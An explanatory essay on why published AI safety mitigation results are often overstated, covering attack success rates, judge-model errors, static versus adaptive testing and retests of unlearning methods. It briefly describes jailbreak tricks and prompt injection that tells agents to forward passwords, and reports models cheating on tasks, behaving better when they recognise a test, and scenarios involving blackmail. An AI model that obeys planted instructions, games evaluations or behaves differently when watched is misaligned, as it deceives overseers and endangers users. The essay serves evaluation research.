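# How overstated AI safety mitigation results spread, and how to audit them

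## What a safety mitigation result is and what it means to overstate one

A safety mitigation is a method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause a given harm. Most published work on mitigations concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. A mitigation result is a published measurement offered as evidence that a mitigation works. Companies cite such results when they release a model. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat safety tests as their main empirical basis for oversight.

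The most familiar mitigation is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it declines to write malware or explain how to build a weapon. Attackers try to "jailbreak" the model, which means rewording a request until the model complies. In some crude jailbreaks, the attacker adds a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure", or writes the request in Base64, a scheme for encoding data as letters and digits.

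Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of making it less willing to use that knowledge. Developers train the model further so that it loses one body of information, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, while keeping the rest. They then typically use exam questions to check that the model does worse on that subject and about as well as before on others.

AI agents read emails, web pages and files on a user's behalf. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can plant an instruction, such as one to forward the user's passwords, and the agent may follow it as if the user had asked. This attack is called prompt injection. Some defences filter the incoming text, some train the model to ignore planted instructions, and others compare each action with the task the user set.

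### What a mitigation paper measures

Researchers usually test a mitigation by running a set of attacks against a model, adding the mitigation, and running the attacks again. They most often compare the attack success rate, the share of attempts to produce a harmful outcome that succeed on a given test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) break this rate into four parts: a system with particular settings, a set of harmful requests, a method for turning each request into an attack, and a judge that marks each response as a success or a failure. A change in any of these can change the rate even when the mitigation stays the same. Careful papers also report how well the model still does ordinary work, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

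A person can judge the responses, but there are often thousands of them, so some researchers use a program that looks for stock phrases. Many use a judge model, an AI model that decides whether another model's output counts as harmful. Researchers use either method to estimate whether an expert applying the stated criteria would call the response harmful.

Researchers can check the stand-in against human judgement. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, had three human experts label 50 responses from each type of attack, then used the judge model that agreed best with the majority label. That judge's agreement score was 0.983, compared with 0.991 among the experts themselves. The choice of judge can still matter a good deal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used both a keyword judge and a judge model to mark responses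 from 79 models. The two judges ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.87) but gave different absolute attack success rates. After a change of judge like this, a claim that one model resists attacks better than another may be more likely to hold than a claim that attacks succeed only 3% of the time.

The other big choice is how to choose the attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of inputs chosen without regard to the mitigation, while an adaptive test uses inputs chosen with that mitigation in mind. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example of each for prompt injection. Its static attacks are fixed templates from a public benchmark. Its adaptive attacks are procedures that repeatedly try an injection against the defence, observe the result and revise the wording, without access to the model's internals.

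Static tests, which reuse fixed sets of known prompts, take few resources and are easy to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which reports breaking 12 well-known defences fully or substantially with stronger attacks, describes such tests as now common practice. The prompts worked on some earlier model when they were published, but they may not be a serious threat to the model under test.

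### When a claim goes beyond its evidence

Suppose refusal training cuts a model's attack success rate from 40% to 5% on 500 prompts. That statement describes one experiment, and it is true if the researchers counted correctly. "The method reduces jailbreaks" is a bigger claim, because it generalises from those 500 prompts to attacks nobody ran. "The method makes the model safe" is bigger still, because it also assumes that being safe means refusing these requests. Chouldechova and colleagues call these descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, and point out that the same distinctions apply in medicine. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment, the difference is a fact about the study, but calling the drug superior is a judgement that depends on who the patients were and on things like side effects and cost.

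An overstated result is a claim whose strength or scope exceeds what its evidence supports, whatever the author's intent. An auditor can look for one where a paper moves from description to advice. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workable rule for this. A claim is normative if the abstract, the conclusion or the policy implications argue for a deployment decision, or argue that a risk threshold has been crossed or that a mitigation is adequate. One of the paper's examples is a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set. The figure describes a test result, and it becomes normative when someone uses it to argue that the model is safe enough to release.

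*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a claim that was too broad, a problem that can occur even when every measurement is accurate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. The top claim in this one was that a model in some deployment could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers judged the claim "materially broader" than the argument supporting it. The model and the deployment were unfilled placeholders, while the evidence covered specific model versions in a loosely defined internal setting. The safety case also lacked a precise definition of "severe harm".

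Overstatement differs from fraud because an author can badly overstate a result while reporting every number correctly and disclosing every method. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) explains that the US rules for research with Public Health Service funding define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error and differences of opinion.

Honest error is different again, because the work itself contains a mistake that its authors did not know about. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an influential OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. That paper presented an exact formula for how far one probability distribution is from another, but later researchers showed that the formula gave only a loose upper bound. An honest error can produce an overstated claim, but the remedy is to fix the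 mistake, whereas the remedy for plain overstatement is to narrow the wording or do a better test.

A result can also go out of date. In *Corrections and Version Control*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reserves corrections for errors of fact that authors should have recognised at the time of publication, and does not count "evolving science and methods" as errors. In AI this line is hard to draw. Suppose a defence passes every attack known in 2024 and fails against one invented in 2026. If the authors claimed only that it resisted the attacks of 2024, their claim was sound and has aged. If they claimed that it stops jailbreaks, the result was already overstated when they published it, and the later attack revealed this.

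Biomedical researchers call the reporting side of this problem "spin". Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, defined it for trials that found no statistically significant difference in their main outcome. They counted as spin any reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present the treatment as beneficial anyway or distract the reader from the nonsignificant result. They found spin in the abstract's conclusions in 42 of 72 such reports. The same researchers, quoted in *"Spin" in wound care research*, say spin may come from ignorance, unconscious bias or "wilful intent to deceive". A reader usually can't tell which, so it makes sense to leave motive out of the definition.

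Later researchers widened the term "spin". *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* uses it for any reporting strategy, intentional or not, that makes a treatment's benefit look greater than the data show. This definition is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't require a failed main outcome, as much medical work on spin does. For example, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* measures distortion against the endpoint that each trial's investigators fixed in advance, which makes a switch of analysis or a sudden emphasis on a subgroup easy to notice.

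Spin is also narrower than overstatement. A reader can often find spin by comparing a paper's conclusions with its own results. But a mitigation paper's abstract can match its results exactly and still overstate what the mitigation does, because the attacks used to test it were weak.

### How the two fields publish

AI researchers commonly post papers on the public repository arXiv as preprints, before peer review. The review then happens mostly at conferences rather than journals. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, allows preprints while a paper is under review and tells reviewers not to search for them (NeurIPS handbook, 2026). So a mitigation result can be public and in use for months before any reviewer has reported on it.

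Large conferences review papers on a scale that few journals face. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and relied on 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews. It accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the submissions and about 39% of those that received a decision. Reviewers have a few weeks, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue from their own experience that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer.

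After acceptance, a paper can usually change very little. NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes for a short period after the conference. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board with the power to remove a clearly flawed paper, no way to attach an erratum, and no way to compel a withdrawal. This is generally true, with some exceptions. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status for a breach of its ethics code, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes the proceedings of many computing conferences, has a formal policy on corrections and retractions. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* also announced that reproducibility studies have an official track at the conference for the first time in 2026.

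Companies can also publish safety results without going through reviewers. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the model's safety tests, and sometimes a longer technical or risk report. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that these documents typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but too little material for an outsider to rerun the tests. They use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as their example because its disclosure was the most cooperative they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies published their own evaluations, but key sections of the risk report remained redacted.

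A clinical trial goes through more checks, and the first comes before there is any result. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* states that journals should require investigators to enter a trial in a public registry at or before the time the first patient consents. The entry names the primary outcome, the measure by which the investigators will judge the treatment. This is meant to prevent selective reporting, because an investigator who measures ten things and writes up only the one that improved leaves public evidence of it. The ICMJE considers that registering later, when submitting the manuscript, does not serve this purpose. Mitigation papers normally have no comparable record, so researchers can try several benchmarks, judges and attack methods, and readers see only the ones they kept.

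A trial report then goes to a journal, which stays responsible for it. If someone finds an error, the journal should publish a notice listing the changes, post a corrected version, and keep the old versions, marked as superseded. ICMJE provides for retraction when the error invalidates the conclusions. Medical papers have still contained spin despite these safeguards, as the 42 abstracts show, but a critic can compare a paper with its registered plan and raise any discrepancy with the journal, which has to respond.

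### An average effect and an absence

Even with better publishing rules, the two fields would still be trying to show different things. A randomised trial usually estimates an average treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone in a population had the treatment minus the average if no one had. Nobody can observe both outcomes in the same person, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable in expectation. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* explains that in an ideal trial, the difference between the group averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the effect. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* notes that chance can leave a single trial unbalanced, and that an average is of limited use when patients respond very differently. Still, a drug that raises survival from 40% to 65% is a good drug, and the patients who die despite taking it do not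 refute the claim that it raises survival.

A mitigation claim is usually a claim that something will not happen, often even when a capable opponent is trying to cause it. For the invented model above, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 5%. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 50 times still has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The fall is a real improvement on average, but it does little to stop a patient attacker, who may need only one successful prompt injection to steal a password.

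Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, separates two easily confused questions: whether researchers must show that an ability is present or that a hazard is absent, and whether they measure average or worst-case performance. A paper can get one right and miss the other, for instance by looking for hazardous behaviour but reporting only its mean rate. Navaie considers a score of 99.9% less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule out those cases.

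This problem is an old one in computer security. Herley's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* argues that observation can show that a system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. The next attack could always refute a claim that a countermeasure is sufficient.

A clean test result is still evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates how far such a result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that a model produces harm at rate p and that it does so at half that rate. If n prompts produce no harm, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2)) to the power n. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set called AdvBench, and p at 1%, the odds fall about fourteenfold, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With p at 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, so the odds hardly change. With p at one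 in 100,000, a tenfold shift would take roughly 460,000 clean prompts. A clean benchmark result can therefore support a claim about common harms, but it provides almost no evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

Kaur recalls that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as proof of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led to trials large enough to support the claims made. The comparison with AI safety is limited because an attacker can study a published defence and design around it, whereas an illness does not usually change in response to treatment (bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are the nearest exception). Testing a defence with prompts drawn at a fixed rate from a fixed set does not represent such an attacker.

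Kaur extends the calculation to attackers by asking how often an attack procedure would succeed against an unsafe model and against a safe one. If those rates were 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If both were 90%, the failure would be uninformative. Likewise, when nearly every current model resists a set of old jailbreaks, whether or not it is well protected, resisting them is almost no evidence that a new mitigation works.

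## How test design makes a mitigation look stronger than it is

Attackers can use attacks that nobody tested. A determined attacker will use the best attack they can find, so a defence's robustness depends on the highest success rate among all the attacks feasible for that attacker. Researchers can run only some of those attacks, so the highest rate they observe is a lower bound on the true maximum. Testing more attacks can raise the observed rate but can't lower it.

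Suppose that three attacks succeed 0%, 2% and 60% of the time against some defended model. Researchers who ran only the first two would report that the defence almost always works. If they ran all three and averaged, they would report 21%. An attacker who knew about the third would succeed 60% of the time, and there might be a fourth. (In practice the lower bound is approximate, since luck or a bad judge can push a measured rate above the true one.)

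### Testing only some of the attacks

Herley points out that tests can reveal insecurity but cannot prove security. This is true even for a single input. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that a failed search for a rewording that changes a model's output rules out only the rewordings tried.

Which attacks are feasible depends on the attacker. Someone using a company's chatbot may only be able to send it text, but someone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that tests which only vary the input can miss the worst failures, and that testers should also alter the model's internals or train it further. All its experiments used models derived from one small Llama model, so it's unclear how well the details apply to other models.

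When a test set is fixed, it is easy to overlook feasible attacks that it leaves out. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of several defences had measured effectiveness mainly with a single planted instruction, which told the model to print one fixed phrase. A model can learn to ignore that instruction and still obey others, and attacks succeeded more often when Jia and colleagues varied the planted tasks. Public test sets can also end up in a model's training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training and test data overlap.

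Testing a mitigation with a variety of strong attacks helps reveal its weaknesses. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains that one weak attack can miss a vulnerability, so researchers studying image classifiers, where this problem is older, combine different attacks to make up for each other's failures. The paper adds that current combinations still leave an unknown gap to the worst case. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that averaging results over inputs also hides the inputs that are easiest to attack.

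### Too few attempts

Testing an attack only once per request can understate the risk, even when it is the right attack to test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87%.

Even if no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate may be high enough for a persistent attacker to get through. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. After 500 trials with no successful attack, the bound is about 0.6%. An attacker with that success rate would have about a 70% chance of getting through within 200 attempts. The bound applies only to attempts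 drawn in the same way as the tested ones, so a better attack could succeed more often.

Real attempts are usually not independent. VentureBeat reports prompt injection results by number of attempts from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have reached 86% after ten. Some test scenarios probably resist the attack almost every time while others give way quickly. The formula is therefore too pessimistic in this case, but a reader who saw only the 17.8% would still badly underestimate a persistent attacker. With safeguards, the success rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, so the accuracy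 of "Claude Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" depends heavily on where the model is used.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful, such as a comparison of the rates before and after a mitigation. They distinguish the measured attack success rate from the probability it is supposed to estimate. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as harm, which population of harmful requests they care about, what the attacker can do, and how they combine the results of several attempts into one verdict.

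The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the two probabilities. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a good estimate of its own probability. A larger sample doesn't fix a failure of either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues compare a failure of coherence to judging one drug by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

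Some published jailbreak studies compare methods that were given different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established one. But they generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and counted a success if the best one passed the judge, while the established method got a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

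A mitigation can also look stronger than it is if the undefended model is tested with more attempts than the defended one. Suppose a mitigation does nothing, so each attack attempt has a 5% chance of success with or without it. If researchers allow 50 attempts on the undefended model and one on the defended model, they will report a fall from about 92% to 5%. This can happen by accident when a paper copies its "before" figure from earlier work that counted differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the released code, so readers may not be able to tell whether two figures are comparable.

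Weak baselines are a related problem. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts, but sent the plain harmful requests they used for comparison only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to one of the same models 50 times, with a setting that makes its responses more random, they got a success rate of 83%. The best jailbreak had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges, so by Chouldechova and colleagues' own argument the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of a sophisticated method's apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the number of tries.

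A test set can include requests that are harmless or only borderline. Chu and colleagues' set included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. It also had ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly fine. A mitigation that taught a model to refuse all of these requests would get a much lower attack success rate, mostly by refusing ordinary questions.

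### Errors by the judge

Two numbers describe how a judge model errs. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true harm rate is h, then on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

A mitigation can change the reported harm rate without changing the true rate if it changes the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses the judge catches. Suppose the true harm rate is 40% with and without the mitigation, and the judge never flags a harmless response. The judge catches 90% of the untreated model's harmful responses. The treated model phrases its harmful responses differently, perhaps with more apologies and caveats, and the judge catches only 50% of them. The reported rates are then 36% and 20%, an apparent reduction of 44% even though the true rate is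 the same.

Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The sensitivity and specificity have to come from responses that people have labelled, and this is where it's easy to go wrong. In the example, labelling only the untreated model's responses and using its 90% sensitivity for both models would leave the false 44% reduction intact:

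| | Untreated model | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Reported rate | 36% | 20% |
| Corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected with the untreated model's sensitivity | 40% | 22% |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same correction for judge errors on two models can make the worse one look better. In a comparison on biology exam questions, the judge was much worse at grading one model than the other, and the corrected scores ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. The risk grows as the judge's sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, the value for random guessing, because the correction then divides by almost zero.

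*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge as well as the test sample. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity reports a rate of 30%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce the 30%. Even with unlimited test responses, researchers would need about 200 human-labelled examples to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points.

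A reported rate of zero is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that monitor customer transactions, argues that a 0% rate from a judge puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. Calculating a limit requires knowing the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful responses it catches. The earlier bound of 3/n is then divided by the sensitivity, so for 500 responses and a judge that catches one harmful response in five, it rises from 0.6% to 3%.

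Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a safety judge's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can distort a comparison between two systems even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other.

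*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Most of their errors overstated attack success, which would make a mitigation look weaker than it is. The human labellers saw only responses that another judge had already flagged, so the sample contained many hard cases and couldn't show how many harmful responses that judge had missed.

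False alarms can make a good mitigation look less effective than it is. If a judge catches every harmful response but also wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones from both models, a mitigation that halves the harm rate from 40% to 20% will appear to cut it from 52% to 36%. An unvalidated judge can therefore bias the result for or against the mitigation, and evaluators can't tell which without labels from both models.

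### Checking only the final answer

A judge can also be perfectly accurate about the text it reads and still miss harm that appears elsewhere. Tests of unlearning usually read only the model's answers. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models working as agents and counted a secret as leaked if it appeared in any of six places: answers, written reasoning, requests to tools, tool results, retrieved documents or summaries.

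In one case, an agent looked up a person's date of birth in a database. A filter removed the date from the agent's answer, so a test that checks only the answer would count it as forgotten, but the exact date was still in the tool result. When a secret was in the agent's prompt or document store, two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, detected no leak, although the agents leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries.

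That last comparison is somewhat harsh on the older benchmarks, whose designers meant them to test what a model's weights contain. Removing a fact from the weights doesn't remove it from a database. Whether a leak in a tool result matters also depends on who can read the agent's records. But when an operator tells a regulator that personal data is gone, that claim covers the whole system, so the wider test is the right one to use.

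Yu and colleagues raise a second problem, which applies even to the weights. A test that looks only for the secret will count a refusal, or nonsense from a broken model, as forgetting. Their score credits forgetting only if the agent still works, and none of the 20 published weight-editing methods they ran demonstrably removed the secret.

### Losing usefulness

Most mitigations make a model somewhat less useful, and a paper can hide this by choosing an easy comparison. StruQ and SecAlign, two papers on defences that train a model to ignore planted instructions, measured usefulness by having a judge model compare their models' answers with those of davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The defended and undefended models beat davinci003 about equally often, so the papers concluded that the defences preserved usefulness.

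Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models with the undefended one. The judge preferred StruQ's answers 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%, whereas an equally good model would win about half the time. On one set of tasks with known answers, the undefended model scored 0.65, StruQ 0.54 and SecAlign 0.48. On another, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for StruQ and 0.34 for SecAlign. Comparing the defended models with a weak enough opponent can't reveal losses of this size, because almost any model would beat it.

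The usual summary metric for defences that detect attacks is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random clean input. AUC measures how well the detector ranks inputs, but a deployed detector also needs a cut-off score above which it blocks them. Jia and colleagues found that a detector called PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but, at its default cut-off, flagged 89% of the clean inputs.

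System cards sometimes report both sides of the trade-off. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that on cyber-related coding tests the model refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without its production safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious requests least often. A reader who saw only half of either result could easily mistake a shift along the trade-off for an improvement or a decline in safety.

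### Models that recognise a test

Testing a mitigation means assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. But current models can often tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test measures its behaviour under observation, and a mitigation may appear to work because it made the model better at recognising tests.

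*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some direct evidence of the effect on a recent model. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. So the newer model cheated about 40% less than the older one when the line was absent and 87% less when it was present. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested only one line in one artificial task, but I expect more results like this as models improve.

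It is difficult to measure how often models recognise a test. One method is to count how often a model mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards whether the interaction had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified it as one 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5%. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

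Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked such signs to a substantive choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because readers can't adjust a safety score for a bias whose size and direction are unknown.

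*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* notes an earlier finding that artificially raising or lowering test awareness shifts safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. The evidence reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is also mixed. In one experiment, reasoning about being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions, so part of the gain from training against scheming may come from models recognising the test. In another, models scored as safer after being trained on documents describing how evaluations work, though they never mentioned a test.

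When a model recognises that it is being tested, it is sometimes sensible to withhold the results. Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that the model had shown clear signs of recognising the test in all three core scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real case.

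### What static tests are good for

Researchers who use static tests can reasonably answer much of this criticism, first by pointing to limits on computing. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, notes that stronger attacks usually take more computing, and that attacks that take less can still provide a useful baseline. Jia and colleagues had benchmarks of 4,900 and 1,000 attack cases, but to save computing they ran their most computationally demanding attacks on only 50 and 25 of them. With 25 cases, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for 4,900 independent cases.

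Static tests are also easier to compare, because two teams can run the same prompts with the same number of attempts, though they still need to validate the judge on both models. The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill and patience, so a low attack success rate may reflect a good defence or a weak attacker.

Many people who misuse a model are not sophisticated. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attackers with limited access should do no better than a strong adaptive attacker who knows everything about the defended model, so a defence that survives the strong attacker should also hold against casual ones. But a defence that fails against the strong attacker might still stop nearly everyone who pastes in a prompt they found online. A static test of such prompts measures this directly, which is useful to a company with millions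 of ordinary users.

Casual attackers can copy expert ones. Once someone publishes a prompt that beats a defence, anyone can use it without skill, and last year's test set won't contain it. A static test can keep measuring unsophisticated misuse only if its maintainers add new prompts as these spread, which makes its results less comparable with older ones.

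## What happened when published mitigations were tested again

Several research groups have retested published mitigations for language models, usually under harder conditions. Most of the mitigations protected much less than the first tests suggested. A few remained effective, though some of these made the model much less useful. In the best-documented case, the original figures were accurate, but the developers drew the wrong conclusions from them.

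### Unlearning

Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model often measure success with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material. Guessing gives a score of about 25%, so a method looks successful if it lowers a model's score from 70% to 25%.

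Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, ran five unlearning methods on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They first asked the WMDP questions directly. Then they tried several ways of drawing out the missing answers and recorded the highest score. (They dropped one technique because its prompts often gave away part of the answer.) They also asked 100 harmless expert questions on neighbouring topics in each domain, to see whether unlearning had damaged knowledge it should have left alone. These are the biology results for Llama-3-8B:

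| Method | WMDP, asked directly | WMDP, best recovery attempt | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% |
| simNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% |

On direct questions, RMU and simNPO do about equally well. But a determined questioner can raise the simNPO model's score back to 60%, not far below the original model's, while the RMU model's score rises only to 28%.

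RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous topics towards random noise, therefore held up, but the Llama model also lost a lot of ordinary knowledge. Its score fell from 100% to 26% on the harmless biology questions and from 60% to 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the cybersecurity test, the model treated with RMU scored 27% with or without recovery attempts. But its MMLU score had dropped to 23%, about what guessing gives, so RMU seems to have broken the model instead of making it forget one subject.

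RMU did better on Zephyr. The model scored 32% on biology when asked directly and 36% after the best recovery attempt, and its MMLU score barely changed. Its score on harmless biology questions still fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote the harmless questions and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones, so I wouldn't rely on the exact size of that loss. RMU on Zephyr is still the most convincing unlearning result in the study.

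Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, got more mixed results. They tested models that were supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter, some invented authors or some real public figures, and scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained. The Harry Potter model scored 0.97 before unlearning and 0.57 after, and the best recovery attempt raised that to 0.78. The Harry Potter test used only 35 questions.

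Some of the models that were supposed to forget real people never did. One Llama model's score on questions about those people rose from 0.79 to 0.87 after training with NPO, a method that steers a model away from the correct answers. Another Llama model, which had learned to say that it didn't know, scored 0.46 when asked directly and 0.81 after the best recovery attempt.

But NPO held up fairly well on the invented authors. In one version of the test, it cut the score from 0.73 to 0.26, and the best recovery attempt reached only 0.30. With 80 questions, chance could easily produce a gap that small, and picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates it further. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowledge persists after unlearning. This fits the results for the Harry Potter model well, but on the smaller of the two models used for real people, most recovery attempts lowered the score.

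Developers sometimes find weaknesses in their own methods. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) re-tested UNLEARN, a method they had published a year earlier. They used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. TOFU compares an unlearned model with a model that never saw the facts, and counts the facts as forgotten if a statistical test finds no clear difference between the two (p > 0.1). This criterion is lenient, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. In English, UNLEARN was the only one of seven methods to pass on all three model families.

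After unlearning in English, a Llama 3 model also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it failed in Hindi script. Bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of 400 sampled Hindi translations, so bad translation probably doesn't explain the failure. Lizzo and Heck chose UNLEARN because it was the strongest method in English, and they don't claim that other methods would fail by the same amount. The facts they tested were invented and added late in training, so a model may store real personal data differently.

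Results like these have led some researchers to object to the word "unlearning" itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve it for one guarantee. Take a training set D and a precisely specified part of it, F, that the model should forget. Because training is partly random, a procedure trained on the same data can produce many different models. A method unlearns F if the models it produces are distributed like models trained from scratch on D without F, to within a stated tolerance:

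distance(unlearned models, models retrained without F) ≤ tolerance

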